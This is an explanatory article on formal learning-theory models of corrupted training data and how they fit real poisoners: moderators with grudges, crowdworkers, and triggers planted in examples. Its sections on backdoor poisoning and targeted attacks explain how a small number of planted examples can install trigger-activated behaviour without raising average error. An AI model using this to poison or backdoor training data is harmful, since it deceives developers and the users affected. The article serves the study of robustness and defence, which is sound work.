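# Matching real data poisoners to formal models of corrupted training data

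## The formal models and the questions that tell them apart

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples a machine-learning system learns from. Developers of large language models get those examples from many people: crowdworkers who label them for small payments, annotators who compare a model's answers and pick the better one, web publishers whose pages crawlers collect, and vendors who sell whole datasets. Any of these people can supply bad data, on purpose or through carelessness. Learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with what a learning algorithm can provably achieve, has had formal models of bad training data since 1985. They range from the mildest, in which labels flip at random, to the harshest, in which an opponent reads the entire dataset and rewrites any part of it, up to a limit. A theorem that holds under a mild model can fail completely under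 a harsh one, so anyone relying on such a theorem has to know which model fits the people who supplied the data.

### What a learning guarantee promises

Most of the theory deals with sorting inputs into two classes, a much simpler task than writing text. Suppose an online forum wants software that hides abusive comments. Its moderators collect 1,000 comments and mark each one as abusive or acceptable. Each comment is an input, its mark is a label, the pair is an example, and the 1,000 examples are the training data. A learning algorithm, or "learner", uses the examples to produce a rule for labelling new comments.

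Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of success in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with an adult who tells a small child which pictures in a book show a dog. The child must then recognise dogs in pictures it has not seen. Valiant assumed that inputs come independently from a probability distribution the learner does not know, and that the correct labels follow one rule from a class the learner knows. The average error of the learner's rule is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average error is at most ε. It allows for some error, ε, because no reasonable sample covers every rare case, and for some chance of failure, δ, because the sample might by bad luck be unrepresentative. The framework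 is therefore called "probably approximately correct" learning, or PAC learning.

When the training data are corrupted, theorists still measure a learner's average error on correctly labelled inputs from the clean distribution. The clean data are the examples as they would have been without any corruption. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, Kearns and Li stress that the learner's job is to predict the true labels, not the corrupted ones.

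Large language models fit this frame loosely. In pretraining, one can treat the text so far as the input and the next word as the label. In preference training, the input is a prompt with two answers, and the label records which answer an annotator preferred. The descriptions of corruption apply to such data fairly easily, but most of the numerical guarantees do not, because they tend to assume two labels, a known class of rules and a learner that can search the whole class.

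### Models that corrupt only the label

The simplest model is random classification noise, which Angluin and Laird (1987) introduced in *Learning from Noisy Examples*. The model draws an input, attaches the correct label, and then flips that label with probability η, which is less than 1/2. The probability is the same for every example, and the flips are independent. If a software fault inverts one mark in ten on the forum, and 300 of the 1,000 comments are abusive, about 30 abusive comments will be marked acceptable and about 70 acceptable ones will be marked abusive.

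Under class-conditional noise, each label is flipped with a probability that depends on its true class. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, traces this model to Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell's 1998 analysis of co-training, a method for learning from partly labelled data. The model is closely related to a more general one that Scott Decatur introduced in 1997, in which different regions of the data have different flip rates. Moderators who overlook abuse far more often than they imagine it would produce class-conditional noise. If they miss 30 percent of the abusive comments and wrongly mark 2 percent of the acceptable ones, the forum has about 90 abusive comments marked acceptable and 14 acceptable comments marked abusive. Theorists usually require the two rates to add up to less than 1, so one of them can exceed 1/2. If the rates add up to exactly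 1, the labels carry no information. For example, if 70 percent of abusive comments are marked acceptable and 30 percent of acceptable comments are marked abusive, both kinds of comment are equally likely to be marked abusive.

In Massart noise, the probability of a flip may vary from one input to the next, as long as it never exceeds a fixed bound below 1/2. It is named after the statistician Pascal Massart, who studied the condition with Élodie Nédélec in 2006. On the forum, moderators might misjudge a plain insult one time in a hundred and a sarcastic remark four times in ten, which would make the bound 0.4. Chance still determines each flip, so there is no adversary. Letting the probability vary makes the computation much harder. In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues found the first fast algorithm that works under Massart noise, whatever the distribution of inputs, for halfspaces (rules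 that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold). As Diochnos points out, their guarantee limits the error measured against the noisy labels, not the true ones, to just above the Massart bound.

The agnostic model makes no assumptions about how labels arise. Haussler introduced it in 1992, and Kearns, Schapire and Sellie developed it in 1994. Inputs and labels are drawn as pairs from an arbitrary joint distribution. Even the best rule in the class might not fit them well, so the learner only has to do nearly as well as that rule. *Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) uses "agnostic noise" for the case that matters most here, in which an adversary can change only the labels on a chosen share of the examples. For example, a moderator with a grudge might mark every hostile comment about one politician as acceptable.

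Under the agnostic guarantee, the forum's learned rule can have an error rate on clean comments roughly double the share of labels the moderator changes. Suppose the moderator changes 5 percent of all labels. The true rule then disagrees with 5 percent of the labels the learner sees, so the best rule in the class disagrees with at most 5 percent. A learner that comes within one percentage point of the best finds a rule that disagrees with at most 6 percent of the labels it sees. But 5 percent of those labels are wrong. In the worst case the rule matches all the wrong labels and also disagrees with 6 percent that are right, so its error on clean comments can be as high as 11 percent.

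### Models that corrupt the whole example

Valiant began the study of adversarial corruption in 1985 with a model later called malicious noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a process that generates examples one at a time. Each input is drawn from the clean distribution, and a coin that lands heads with probability η is tossed. On tails, the learner receives the input with its correct label. On heads, the adversary replaces the example with any input and any label. Kearns and Li give this adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but the adversary does not know which examples will be drawn later. Blanc and colleagues also define a stronger variant in which the adversary sees the entire sample first, though coin tosses still determine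 which examples it can corrupt.

On the forum, a 10 percent rate gives the adversary about 100 slots out of 1,000. It could fill all 100 with copies of one invented comment under a false label. It could not choose which existing comments to replace, and the other 900 or so remain a random sample of the clean data. Kearns and Li also had ordinary causes in mind, such as a teacher who is occasionally wrong or a faulty transmission line. They assumed the worst because data corrupted by a hardware fault need not follow any convenient pattern.

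Under nasty noise, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, whereas under malicious noise a coin toss decides for each one. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced the model in 2002, and many statisticians know it as strong contamination. The adversary sees the whole clean sample of n examples before choosing, and can replace the chosen examples with anything. Some definitions cap the number of replacements at ηn. Blanc and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, let it vary like the number of heads in n tosses of that coin, so their version differs from malicious noise only in who picks the examples. Being able to pick lets the adversary delete evidence. Suppose 60 of the forum's comments contain a certain slur. A nasty adversary who may replace 100 examples can remove all 60 and still have 40 replacements left, so the learner never sees a genuine comment containing the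 slur. Under malicious noise at 10 percent, about 54 of those comments survive.

Under additive contamination, the adversary can add examples but cannot change or remove clean ones. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) allows nη/(1 − η) additions to n clean examples, so that corrupted examples make up a share η of the enlarged dataset. For the forum, that means 111 added comments, about a tenth of the new total of 1,111. All 60 comments with the slur stay in the dataset, so an adversary who wants the learner to misjudge them has to add enough contrary examples to outweigh them. The oldest version of this idea is Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model from robust statistics, in which each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − η and otherwise from an arbitrary second distribution fixed in advance.

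### Two meanings of "oblivious"

The phrase "fixed in advance" points to a distinction that cuts across the models, and the usual word for it is confusing. An oblivious adversary commits to a corruption before seeing the sample; an adaptive one chooses after seeing it. Someone who posts 100 misleading comments in the hope that the forum's crawler will collect them is oblivious, and a moderator with the finished file open on a screen is adaptive. In mathematical terms, an oblivious adversary swaps the clean distribution for another one close to it, and the learner's sample then comes from the substitute. There are cases in between. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) classes malicious noise as partially adaptive, because that adversary knows the examples already drawn but not the ones to come. (As the title indicates, the difference can matter less than one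 would expect, though only under conditions that need their own discussion.)

In regression, where the label is a number, "oblivious noise" instead means that the observed label is the true value plus an error that is statistically independent of the input. For example, the forum might want to predict how many replies a comment will attract, but a broken counter adds arbitrary amounts to the recorded figures regardless of the comment. A learner can still recover a linear relationship from enough data, even if the errors are enormous and affect well over half of the examples, because they don't depend on the comment.

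An oblivious adversary, by contrast, can choose corruption that depends on the input. A person who has never seen the training data can still decide beforehand to post only about one politician, and the resulting corruption depends on the input as strongly as possible. So a theorem about oblivious regression noise gives no protection against someone who merely chooses the corruption before seeing the data. Papers on robustness use "oblivious" in both senses, so it is worth checking which one applies before using a result.

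### Five questions

The answers to five questions about a poisoner's access and aims largely determine which formal model fits.

1. What can the attacker change? A paid labeller controls labels and nothing else. A data vendor may control whole examples, while the author of a web page can only add to what is there.
2. Who chooses which examples are open to corruption? It may be chance, for instance a system that assigns comments to moderators at random, or it may be the attacker.
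3. What does the attacker see? The possibilities run from nothing, through the attacker's own share of the data, up to the full training set and the learning algorithm.
4. How does one count the amount? A rate is a share of the data and grows with the dataset. A budget is a number of examples: 100 forged comments are 10 percent of a thousand and one hundredth of a percent of a million. Sometimes the natural unit is neither, and one counts corrupt sources instead, each of which supplies a whole batch of examples.
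5. What counts as harm? It may be a higher average error, or it may be particular behaviour on inputs that the attacker has chosen.

The models defined above give different answers to the first four.

| Model | What changes | Who chooses the examples | What the corruption may depend on | How the amount is counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Label | Chance, one probability for all | Nothing | Rate below 1/2 |
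| Class-conditional noise | Label | Chance | The true class | Two rates, usually with a sum below 1 |
| Massart noise | Label | Chance | The input | Upper bound below 1/2 on every input's rate |
| Agnostic model | Label | No assumption | No assumption | Error of the best rule in the class |
| Malicious noise | Input and label | Chance | True rule, distribution, learner's state, earlier examples | Rate |
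| Nasty noise | Input and label | The adversary | The whole clean sample | Share of the sample |
| Additive contamination | Additions only | Nobody; clean examples stay | The clean sample if adaptive, otherwise only what is known beforehand | Share of the enlarged dataset |

The fifth question has no column because every row would have the same entry, average error. This reliance on average error is the largest gap between the classical theory and the attacks that worry developers of language models. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change a model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs and leave the rest alone. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. If the trigger appears in one clean input out of 100,000, a model that misbehaves every time has an average error only 0.001 percentage points higher than before, and a guarantee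 of 1 percent average error still holds. Kearns and Li consider it reasonable for the framework to neglect rare inputs, since examples that rarely occur in training contribute little to the error, but a backdoor attacker exploits exactly those inputs.

### Noise and poisoning

The literature has never distinguished consistently between noise and attacks, and some early authors treated deliberate poisoning as an extreme case of noise. Diochnos, in his chapter of November 2026, makes two distinctions. Under noise, corruption happens while the data are being generated, and a random process determines which examples the adversary can tamper with, so the number isn't set beforehand. In a poisoning attack, the attacker has a corruption budget from the start and chooses which existing examples to alter or what new ones to inject.

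These criteria correspond to the second and fourth of the five questions, and neither concerns intent. Consider a moderator who hates the forum and lies whenever possible, but who gets a random tenth of the comments to label. Under Diochnos's test, this is adversarial noise. If the same moderator can browse the queue and pick which comments to label, it is poisoning. Nasty noise is also a form of poisoning under this test, despite its name, because its adversary selects the examples. Malicious noise counts as noise in Valiant's one-at-a-time version, but as poisoning in versions where the adversary has a fixed number of corruptions to place after the examples are drawn.

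This is one author's convention. Blanc and colleagues, writing in 2025, use "noise" for both the malicious and nasty models and mention data poisoning as a closely related subject. The older names are too well established to give up, but the distinction is useful because the adversary's choice of which examples to corrupt can greatly affect how much corruption a learner tolerates.

### How much corruption a learner can tolerate

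A learner can tolerate random classification noise at any rate η below one half, given enough data. A rule with true error R disagrees with a noisy label when the rule is wrong and the label survived, which has probability R(1 − η), or when the rule is right and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − R)η. The sum is η + R(1 − 2η). With η at 20 percent, a perfect rule disagrees with 20 percent of the labels, a rule with a true error of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent, and a rule with a true error of 30 percent disagrees with 38 percent. As long as η is below one half, noise shrinks the differences between rules but doesn't change their ranking, so a learner can pick the rule with the fewest disagreements, just as it would with clean data.

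The learner needs a larger sample because the gaps shrink by the factor 1 − 2η, and the standard bound on sample size grows with the inverse square of that factor. In the version Diochnos proves, about 42,000 examples are enough to choose among a million rules with at most 5 percent error and 99 percent confidence when the noise rate is at most 20 percent. At 40 percent, the number rises to about 382,000.

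Malice alone does not increase the number of examples needed. Robert Sloan studied a model in which the coin falls as before and, on heads, an adversary decides whether to flip the label. An adversary who flips at every opportunity produces random noise. Each time the adversary leaves a label correct instead, the true rule has one disagreement fewer and a bad rule has at most one fewer, so the true rule's lead over the bad rule never shrinks. An adversary who controls only labels, and only where the coin allows it, therefore does this learner the most harm by flipping every time.

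Kearns and Li proved that when the adversary can also replace the input, no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the rate of this malicious noise is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. Guaranteeing an error below 10 percent therefore requires a noise rate under about 9.1 percent, and guaranteeing an error below 1 percent requires a rate just under 1 percent. The limit applies to any algorithm, with any amount of computing time and data, and to practically any class of rules. Diochnos's version of the argument requires only that the class contain two rules that agree on one input and differ on another.

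The argument constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. In this example, the forum receives only two kinds of comment. Nine in ten are greetings, which both candidate rules call acceptable. One in ten is a particular joke, which the first rule calls abusive and the second acceptable. A learner that gets the joke wrong has an error of 10 percent, so it must get the joke right to do better. The adversary controls one example in eleven and always uses it to insert the joke with the wrong label. Out of 1,100 examples, 1,000 are honest, and 100 of those show the joke with its correct label. The other 100 are forgeries. The learner therefore sees the joke 200 times, half of them marked abusive and half acceptable. If the other rule were the true one, the adversary would reverse the forged labels and the data would look the same, so collecting more data does not help. If the noise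 rate is higher than one in eleven, the adversary can leave the excess examples honest and produce the same tie. The general threshold comes from setting the rate of honest jokes, (1 − η)ε, equal to the rate of forged ones, η, and solving for η.

Whether the tolerance is near 50 percent or near 9 percent depends on whether corruption can concentrate on one input until it cancels the honest labels there. Suppose a coin flip independent of the input decides whether the adversary can corrupt each example, and the adversary can change only labels. Even if it mislabels the joke at every opportunity, the expected share of wrong labels on the joke cannot exceed η. Because η is below one half, the honest labels keep their majority with enough data. Massart's bound secures the same majority for each input separately. The malicious adversary can also change the inputs, so it can replace every example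 it controls with a mislabeled copy of the joke.

An attacker who picks the examples can achieve the same concentration by changing only labels. Diochnos gives an example with rules that depend only on how many items on a checklist apply to an input. For each possible count, the learner predicts the majority label among the training examples with that count. The attacker selects counts that together cover slightly more than a share ε of the inputs, flips just over half of the labels at each one, and leaves everything else clean. The learner then predicts the wrong label at every selected count, so its error is at least ε, even though the attacker has changed only slightly more than ε/2 of the labels. The construction needs a long checklist, equally likely inputs and a large sample. So a learner may be able to keep its error below 10 percent when each label is flipped at random with probability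 40 percent, but not when an attacker picks slightly more than 5 percent of the labels to flip.

The factor of two that appeared with the moderator's grudge applies generally when the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues, in the paper on nasty noise, give the known limits for rules that always return the same answer to the same input. The lowest error a learner can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, which is the Kearns and Li threshold solved for the error, and 2η under nasty noise. With 5 percent of the data corrupt, these limits are about 5.3 percent and 10 percent, whereas under random flips the error can be made as small as one likes. Rules that can answer at random do somewhat better.

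Kearns and Li show that a learner which minimises disagreements with a large enough sample reaches error ε whenever the malicious noise rate is below ε/4, so the impossibility threshold is within a constant factor of what an exhaustive search achieves. An exhaustive search can also keep the error proportional to η under nasty noise, but it is usually far too slow to run. For algorithms that finish in reasonable time, there is almost no gap between malicious and nasty noise if the learner has to cope with every distribution of inputs, but the gap can be arbitrarily large if it has to cope with only one.

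## How a guarantee fails when the assumed noise is too mild

Suppose the forum's training data have grown to 100,000 comments. Of these, 30,000 are abusive, 2,000 are in Welsh (with the same share of abuse as the rest), and 2,000 are mislabeled. The corruption rate is 2 percent, but how well a learner can still do depends almost entirely on which comments are mislabeled.

### Wrong labels scattered at random

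Suppose first that a software fault flips each label with a probability of 2 percent, and that a candidate rule is wrong on 1,000 of the 100,000 comments. About 20 of those 1,000 have flipped labels, which the rule agrees with, so it disagrees with the other 980. It also disagrees with the flipped labels on about 1,980 of the 99,000 comments it gets right. The total is 2,960 disagreements, compared with 2,000 for the true rule. This matches the previous section's formula for the disagreement rate of a rule with true error R, η + (1 − 2η)R, which is 0.02 + 0.96R here. The flipped labels therefore don't change the ranking of the rules, and the best-fitting rule is still the right one, apart from chance fluctuations in the sample.

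Diochnos proves a bound under which a learner with 100,000 examples can choose among a million rules and be 99 percent confident that its true error is below 2.04 percent. With the noise rate set to zero, the same formula gives 1.96 percent, so the noise raises the bound by only 0.08 percentage points.

A rule that is right about every English comment and wrong about every Welsh one has an average error of only 2 percent, but it fits randomly flipped labels worse than the true rule does. Random flips hit about 40 Welsh labels, so the rule disagrees with the other 1,960. It also disagrees with the 1,960 flipped English labels, for a total of 3,920, while the true rule disagrees with only the 2,000 flipped labels. The wrong rule could fit better only if more than 1,000 Welsh labels flipped, which will not happen in practice when the expected number is 40.

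### The same number of wrong labels in one group

Suppose the wrong labels come from a moderator who dislikes Welsh speakers and inverts every label on a Welsh comment. The moderator marks 600 abusive Welsh comments acceptable and 1,400 acceptable ones abusive. The rule that is wrong about all Welsh comments now matches all 100,000 labels, while the true rule still fails to match 2,000. A learner that picks the best-fitting rule will pick the wrong one, and collecting more data from the same moderator does not help.

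This happens only if the class contains a rule that treats Welsh separately. Otherwise, the true rule might still fit best. The flexibility that makes a large language model useful also lets it tell the languages apart and learn the moderator's grudge.

Massart noise does not cover this moderator, because the model requires a bound below 1/2 on the flip probability, and the moderator flips labels on Welsh comments with probability 1. Flipping 1,001 of the 2,000 labels would have been enough to reverse the majority.

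Class-conditional noise fits just as badly, and an audit might not reveal the problem. The moderator has flipped 600 of 30,000 abusive labels and 1,400 of 70,000 acceptable ones. Both rates are 2 percent, as the software fault would produce. A learner that knows the two rates can try to correct for them. Let *a* be the rate at which abusive comments get the label "acceptable", and *b* the rate of the opposite mistake. If a comment is truly abusive with probability p, its recorded label is "abusive" with probability q = b + (1 − a − b)p. The learner can estimate q from the data and recover p as (q − b)/(1 − a − b). For a Welsh insult, q is 0 and the formula gives about −0.02. For a harmless Welsh comment, q is 1 and the formula gives about 1.02. Neither value is a valid probability, and rounding them to 0 and 1 leaves both verdicts as wrong as before. The correction fails because it uses rates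 averaged over a whole class, which can differ greatly from the rates in a small part of it.

The agnostic guarantee does hold. By the doubling argument in the previous section, if 2 percent of the labels are wrong, the true error is at most 4 percent plus the learning error (the amount by which the learner falls short of the best rule in the class).

All of that error can fall on one group. Suppose the moderator flipped the labels on 2,000 of 3,998 Welsh comments, choosing them so that no available rule could separate the flipped ones from the rest. The true rule would disagree with 2,000 labels, and a rule that inverts the correct labels on Welsh comments would disagree with only 1,998. The learner would therefore choose the inverting rule and be wrong about every Welsh comment, or nearly 4 percent of all comments.

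If the average error is at most 4 percent, the error within a group that makes up a share P of the data is at most 4 percent divided by P. For a group that makes up 4 percent of the data or less, this bound is at least 100 percent, so the learner could be wrong on every example in the group. The guarantee ensures that the learner does better than a coin toss only on groups larger than 8 percent of the data.

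In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) prove how much damage an adversary can force when groups are small. They use the stronger variant of malicious noise, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before acting. One of their measures of unfairness, demographic parity, compares the share of favourable decisions in two groups. On the forum, it would compare the shares of Welsh and English comments that the software leaves up.

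In the worst cases, the adversary has at least an even chance of widening the gap between the groups by α/(2P(1 − P)(1 − α)), up to a maximum of 1, where α is the corruption rate and P is the smaller group's share. This holds for any learner, however large the dataset. When α and P are both 2 percent, that increase is 52 percentage points.

The proof uses the same kind of tie as the forged jokes in the previous section. Two inputs, which together make up about 2 percent of the population, determine which of two rules is right. The adversary inserts the same inputs with the group and the label reversed, as often as the genuine ones appear, so the data look identical whichever rule is right. In one case, the right rule approves about half of the small group and 99 percent of the large one, while the wrong rule approves nobody in the small group and everybody in the large one.

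The wrong rule in that construction is also less accurate overall, so someone might notice. In a second result, accuracy no longer gives the attack away, because the adversary can force a gap α/(2P) larger than the best rule's while the learner's average error stays as low as any rule in the class allows.

| Group's share of the data | Highest error within the group that a 4 percent average allows | Extra gap an adversary can force at 2 percent corruption, with no loss of accuracy |
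|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 50 points |
| 4% | 100% | 25 points |
| 8% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points |
| 50% | 8% | 2 points |

The middle column comes from simple division and ignores the learning error, and the last column comes from Konstantinov and Lampert. The forced gap can be larger under equal opportunity, another measure, which compares the groups only on cases that deserve the favourable outcome. Acceptable Welsh comments make up 1.4 percent of the forum's data, and for a group of that size the adversary can force an extra gap of 71 points without any loss of accuracy.

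These worst cases use specially chosen rules and distributions. If the class includes a rule that approves everything, for example, a learner can always be perfectly fair by returning it. But the dependence on α/P is not an artefact of the constructions. The same paper shows that two fairly natural learners, given enough data, keep the damage within a constant factor of α/P. Earlier researchers had found ways to recover fair rules from corrupted data, some by assuming that only the record of group membership was unreliable. That assumption does not cover the moderator, who changes the labels and leaves that record alone.

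### A trigger that never occurs in clean data

Getting Welsh comments wrong raises the average error because they occur in the clean data, but a backdoor may not raise it at all. Suppose the trigger is a string of characters that nobody would type by accident. Two rules that agree on every ordinary comment have the same average error, even if one of them approves anything that contains the string. We therefore can't use a theorem about average error to determine which of the two the learner returns, even when the data are perfectly clean.

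Manoj and Blum formalize this in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021). The attacker first picks a way of altering inputs that leaves their true label unchanged, such as adding the string to a comment. They then draw examples of one class, alter them, give them the opposite label and add them to the clean data. The attack succeeds if some rule fits the enlarged dataset perfectly and a learner that looks for the best fit misclassifies nearly all altered inputs. With enough clean data, the same learner also does well on ordinary inputs.

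On the forum, 2,000 of the 100,000 examples might be abusive comments with the string added and the label "acceptable". A rule that classifies ordinary comments correctly and labels every comment with the string "acceptable" matches all 100,000 labels, so its average error is zero. The true rule disagrees with 2,000 of the labels.

The number of planted examples the attacker needs depends on how reliable the backdoor has to be and how rich the class of rules is, not on how many clean examples there are. If 2,000 planted comments are enough here, they are also enough among ten million, where they make up 0.02 percent. Assuming a tiny corruption rate therefore doesn't protect a developer. The section on web publishers covers a related experiment on language models with 250 planted documents.

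One example is a rule that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If ordinary comments never use a certain feature, its weight doesn't affect how they are classified, so the learner can set it to anything. If the attacker adds that feature to the planted comments, the learner can fit their labels by giving it a large weight, without changing how the rule classifies ordinary comments. The attacker may not need to know which features are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random direction will usually work if the true rule separates the two classes by a clear margin and the features far outnumber the dimensions the data occupy.

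They call the general version of this slack "memorization capacity", the largest number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the class can label in any way while still matching the true rule on clean data with probability 1. In their framework, a backdoor is possible exactly when this number is at least one.

The framework assumes two classes, a true rule that makes no errors, and a learner that looks only for the best fit. A learner with more information can sometimes do better. For instance, suppose the clean data have a known margin and the trigger cannot move an input as far as that margin. If the learner accepts only a rule that classifies every training example with room to spare, no such rule will fit a sufficiently contaminated dataset, which shows that something is wrong.

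### Too weak an attacker, or the wrong harm

The two examples fail for different reasons. Someone who assumed random noise would expect the error to shrink toward zero as the forum collected more comments, but the moderator prevents this. Switching to the agnostic model or to nasty noise corrects the claim, because the average error does stay near or below 4 percent. Neither model addresses the harm to Welsh speakers, because the guarantee covers only the average error. The trigger example has only this second problem. A learner that returns the backdoored rule has an average error of zero, so it meets the guarantee under every model in the first section, including the harshest.

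A guarantee can also measure the right harm but assume too weak an attacker, as with the fairness methods that trust the labels. The measure of harm and the strength of the attacker therefore need separate checks, because a harsher noise model helps only with the attacker's strength. Papers on robust learning usually put the corruption model in the title and the measure of error in a definition, where it is easy to overlook.

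### Guarantees for a single input

Some theorists have changed how they measure harm. In instance-targeted poisoning, the clean training data and one test input come from the same distribution. The adversary sees both and changes up to a share η of the training data. The learner trains on the result without knowing which input is the target, and it fails if it gets that input wrong. In practice, models aren't retrained for each comment, so the error is best read as the share of inputs on which some attack of that size would succeed.

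Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that when a perfect rule exists, the lowest error a learner can guarantee is proportional to dη. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination.

An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose 60,000 of the forum's 100,000 comments are greetings and the rest are split evenly among ten other kinds, with 4,000 comments each. The class contains every combination of labels for the ten kinds, so d is 10. An adversary who can change 2,000 labels can create a tie on one kind. If it doesn't know the target when it chooses, it endangers 4 percent of inputs. If it does, it can create the tie on the target's kind, so all ten kinds are vulnerable. The learner can only guess on a tied kind and is wrong half the time. Its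 error is then half of 40 percent, or 20 percent, which is ten times the 2 percent corruption rate.

At 2 percent corruption, dη already reaches 1 for a class with a VC dimension of 50, and large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. The guarantee also requires the target to come from the clean distribution. An input with a trigger never does, so the guarantee does not cover backdoors either.

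We can know that few inputs are vulnerable without knowing whether a particular answer is safe. The learner that Hanneke and colleagues construct can attach a number to each prediction, and replacing up to that many training examples would not change the prediction. This certifies stability, which is weaker than correctness. For example, software that approves every comment regardless of its training data is perfectly stable, even though it wrongly approves the comments it should reject.

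*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that certifies its answers as correct. For each new comment, the learner finds the best-fitting rule that calls it abusive and the best-fitting rule that calls it acceptable. It gives the answer of the rule that disagrees with fewer training examples, and reports a tolerance equal to the other rule's number of disagreements minus one. If the answer were wrong, the true rule would give the other answer, so it would disagree with more training examples than the tolerance, and all of those examples would be corrupted. The answer is therefore correct as long as the number of corrupted examples does not exceed the tolerance.

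Suppose this learner classifies a Welsh insult after the moderator has inverted all 2,000 Welsh labels, and every rule in the class gets Welsh either entirely right or entirely wrong. The best rule that calls the insult acceptable disagrees with none of the labels, and the best rule that calls it abusive disagrees with 2,000. The learner answers "acceptable", with a guarantee that applies only if at most 1,999 examples are corrupt. The answer is wrong, but the guarantee is still true because the moderator corrupted 2,000. An operator who thinks that 2 percent of the data might be corrupt would treat this as no answer. The same happens with an abusive comment that contains the trigger, because the certificate holds for any input, including ones the clean distribution never produces.

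The certificate requires the true rule to be in the class and the operator to have some reason to believe that the number of corrupted examples is limited. The learner also has to carry out the two searches, which can be very slow. Even then, an attacker who can't cause a confident mistake may still be able to push the tolerance on chosen comments so low that the answers are useless.

Balcan and colleagues also show that a learner can certify an input against every attack of size η exactly when all rules within 2η of the true one agree on it. The factor of two again comes from a tie between rules. If two rules differ on 4 percent of the training data, an adversary can label half of those examples by each rule, leaving the dataset 2 percent away from both.

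For inputs with nine numerical features, spread evenly over a ball, and rules that weight the features, the paper's formula lets a learner be confident on over 80 percent of inputs when 1 percent of the data is poisoned. At 2 percent poisoning, the figure falls to about 61 percent, and it reaches zero once there are more than about 60 features. The guarantee is weakest for the richest classes of rules. If the class can give any single comment either label without changing its other answers, the two searches always tie on a comment that is new to the learner, and it has to abstain. So the method in this form offers little to anyone training a large network, although its definition of a trustworthy answer is good.

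Most of these results assume that a perfect rule exists, but honest moderators disagree on many comments. Hanneke and colleagues show that an adversary can then force any learner that doesn't use randomness to make at least twice the error of the best rule. Suppose 100,000 honest moderators label one sarcastic comment and split almost evenly. By chance alone, the number who call it abusive will typically vary by about 160. An attacker who can change a few hundred labels can therefore usually control the prediction of a learner that follows the majority. The attacker sees which label the next moderator will give and tips the majority the other way, so the learner is wrong nearly every time, while random guessing would be wrong only half the time.

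Randomness helps because the learner's probability of giving each answer can change gradually. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) uses a learner that picks each rule with a probability that falls exponentially as the rule's disagreements with the training data increase. With a single disputed comment, suppose the learner randomizes its answer whenever the share of "abusive" labels is within some distance w of one half. Randomizing lowers accuracy by up to about w, and an attacker who shifts the share by η changes the answer with probability about η/w. These two quantities are equal when w is about √η.

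For a class of VC dimension d, the extra error is about √(dη), and Chornomaz and colleagues prove that no learner can do better, up to logarithmic factors. A learner can achieve this even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices in advance. At 2 percent corruption and with constants ignored, the extra error is still about 14 percentage points for a single disputed comment, compared with about 2 points when a perfect rule exists.

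## Crowdworkers who guess, copy an AI or collude

Crowdsourcing platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific let a client split a job into thousands of small tasks, which strangers complete for small payments. Suppose the forum hires such workers to label its 100,000 comments. They control only the labels and cannot forge or delete comments. Their mistakes may be random, or they may depend on the true class, the particular comment, or a plan agreed with other workers. The forum can buy several labels for each comment and compare them, which works well as long as the workers make their mistakes independently.

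### Guessing and carelessness

In the 404 Media article *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) quotes a contractor who either chooses answers at random without paying attention or picks the worst one on purpose, a habit the next section covers. A guess between two options is wrong half the time, whatever the input. If guessers label a random tenth of the forum's comments, about 5,000 labels are wrong. This is random classification noise at a rate of 5 percent, which more data will overcome.

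Some workers give every comment the same label. If they label a random tenth of the data and mark it all acceptable, a tenth of the abusive comments get the wrong label and none of the acceptable ones do. This is class-conditional noise. Workers who skim and overlook abuse have a similar effect. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. Of these, 87 percent said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Among those given an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work.

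Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard model of such workers in 1979. Each worker has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer for each true class. One worker might recognise 70 percent of abusive comments and 98 percent of acceptable ones. This worker's "abusive" is strong evidence because they say it 35 times as often about an abusive comment as about an acceptable one (0.70/0.02). Their "acceptable" is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 3.3 (0.98/0.30). A guesser is just as likely to say "abusive" about an acceptable comment as about an abusive one, so their answers carry no information.

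The client knows neither the matrices nor the true labels, but can estimate them together. The usual method first estimates each worker's matrix by comparing their answers with the majority answer for each comment. It then recalculates the probable labels, giving more weight to workers who seem reliable, re-estimates the matrices from those labels, and repeats until the estimates settle. If a worker is right with probability p on both classes, their vote gets a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)). One worker who is right 95 percent of the time outweighs seven who are right 60 percent of the time. A worker who is wrong 90 percent of the time gets a negative weight, so their votes are as useful as those of a worker who is right 90 percent of the time.

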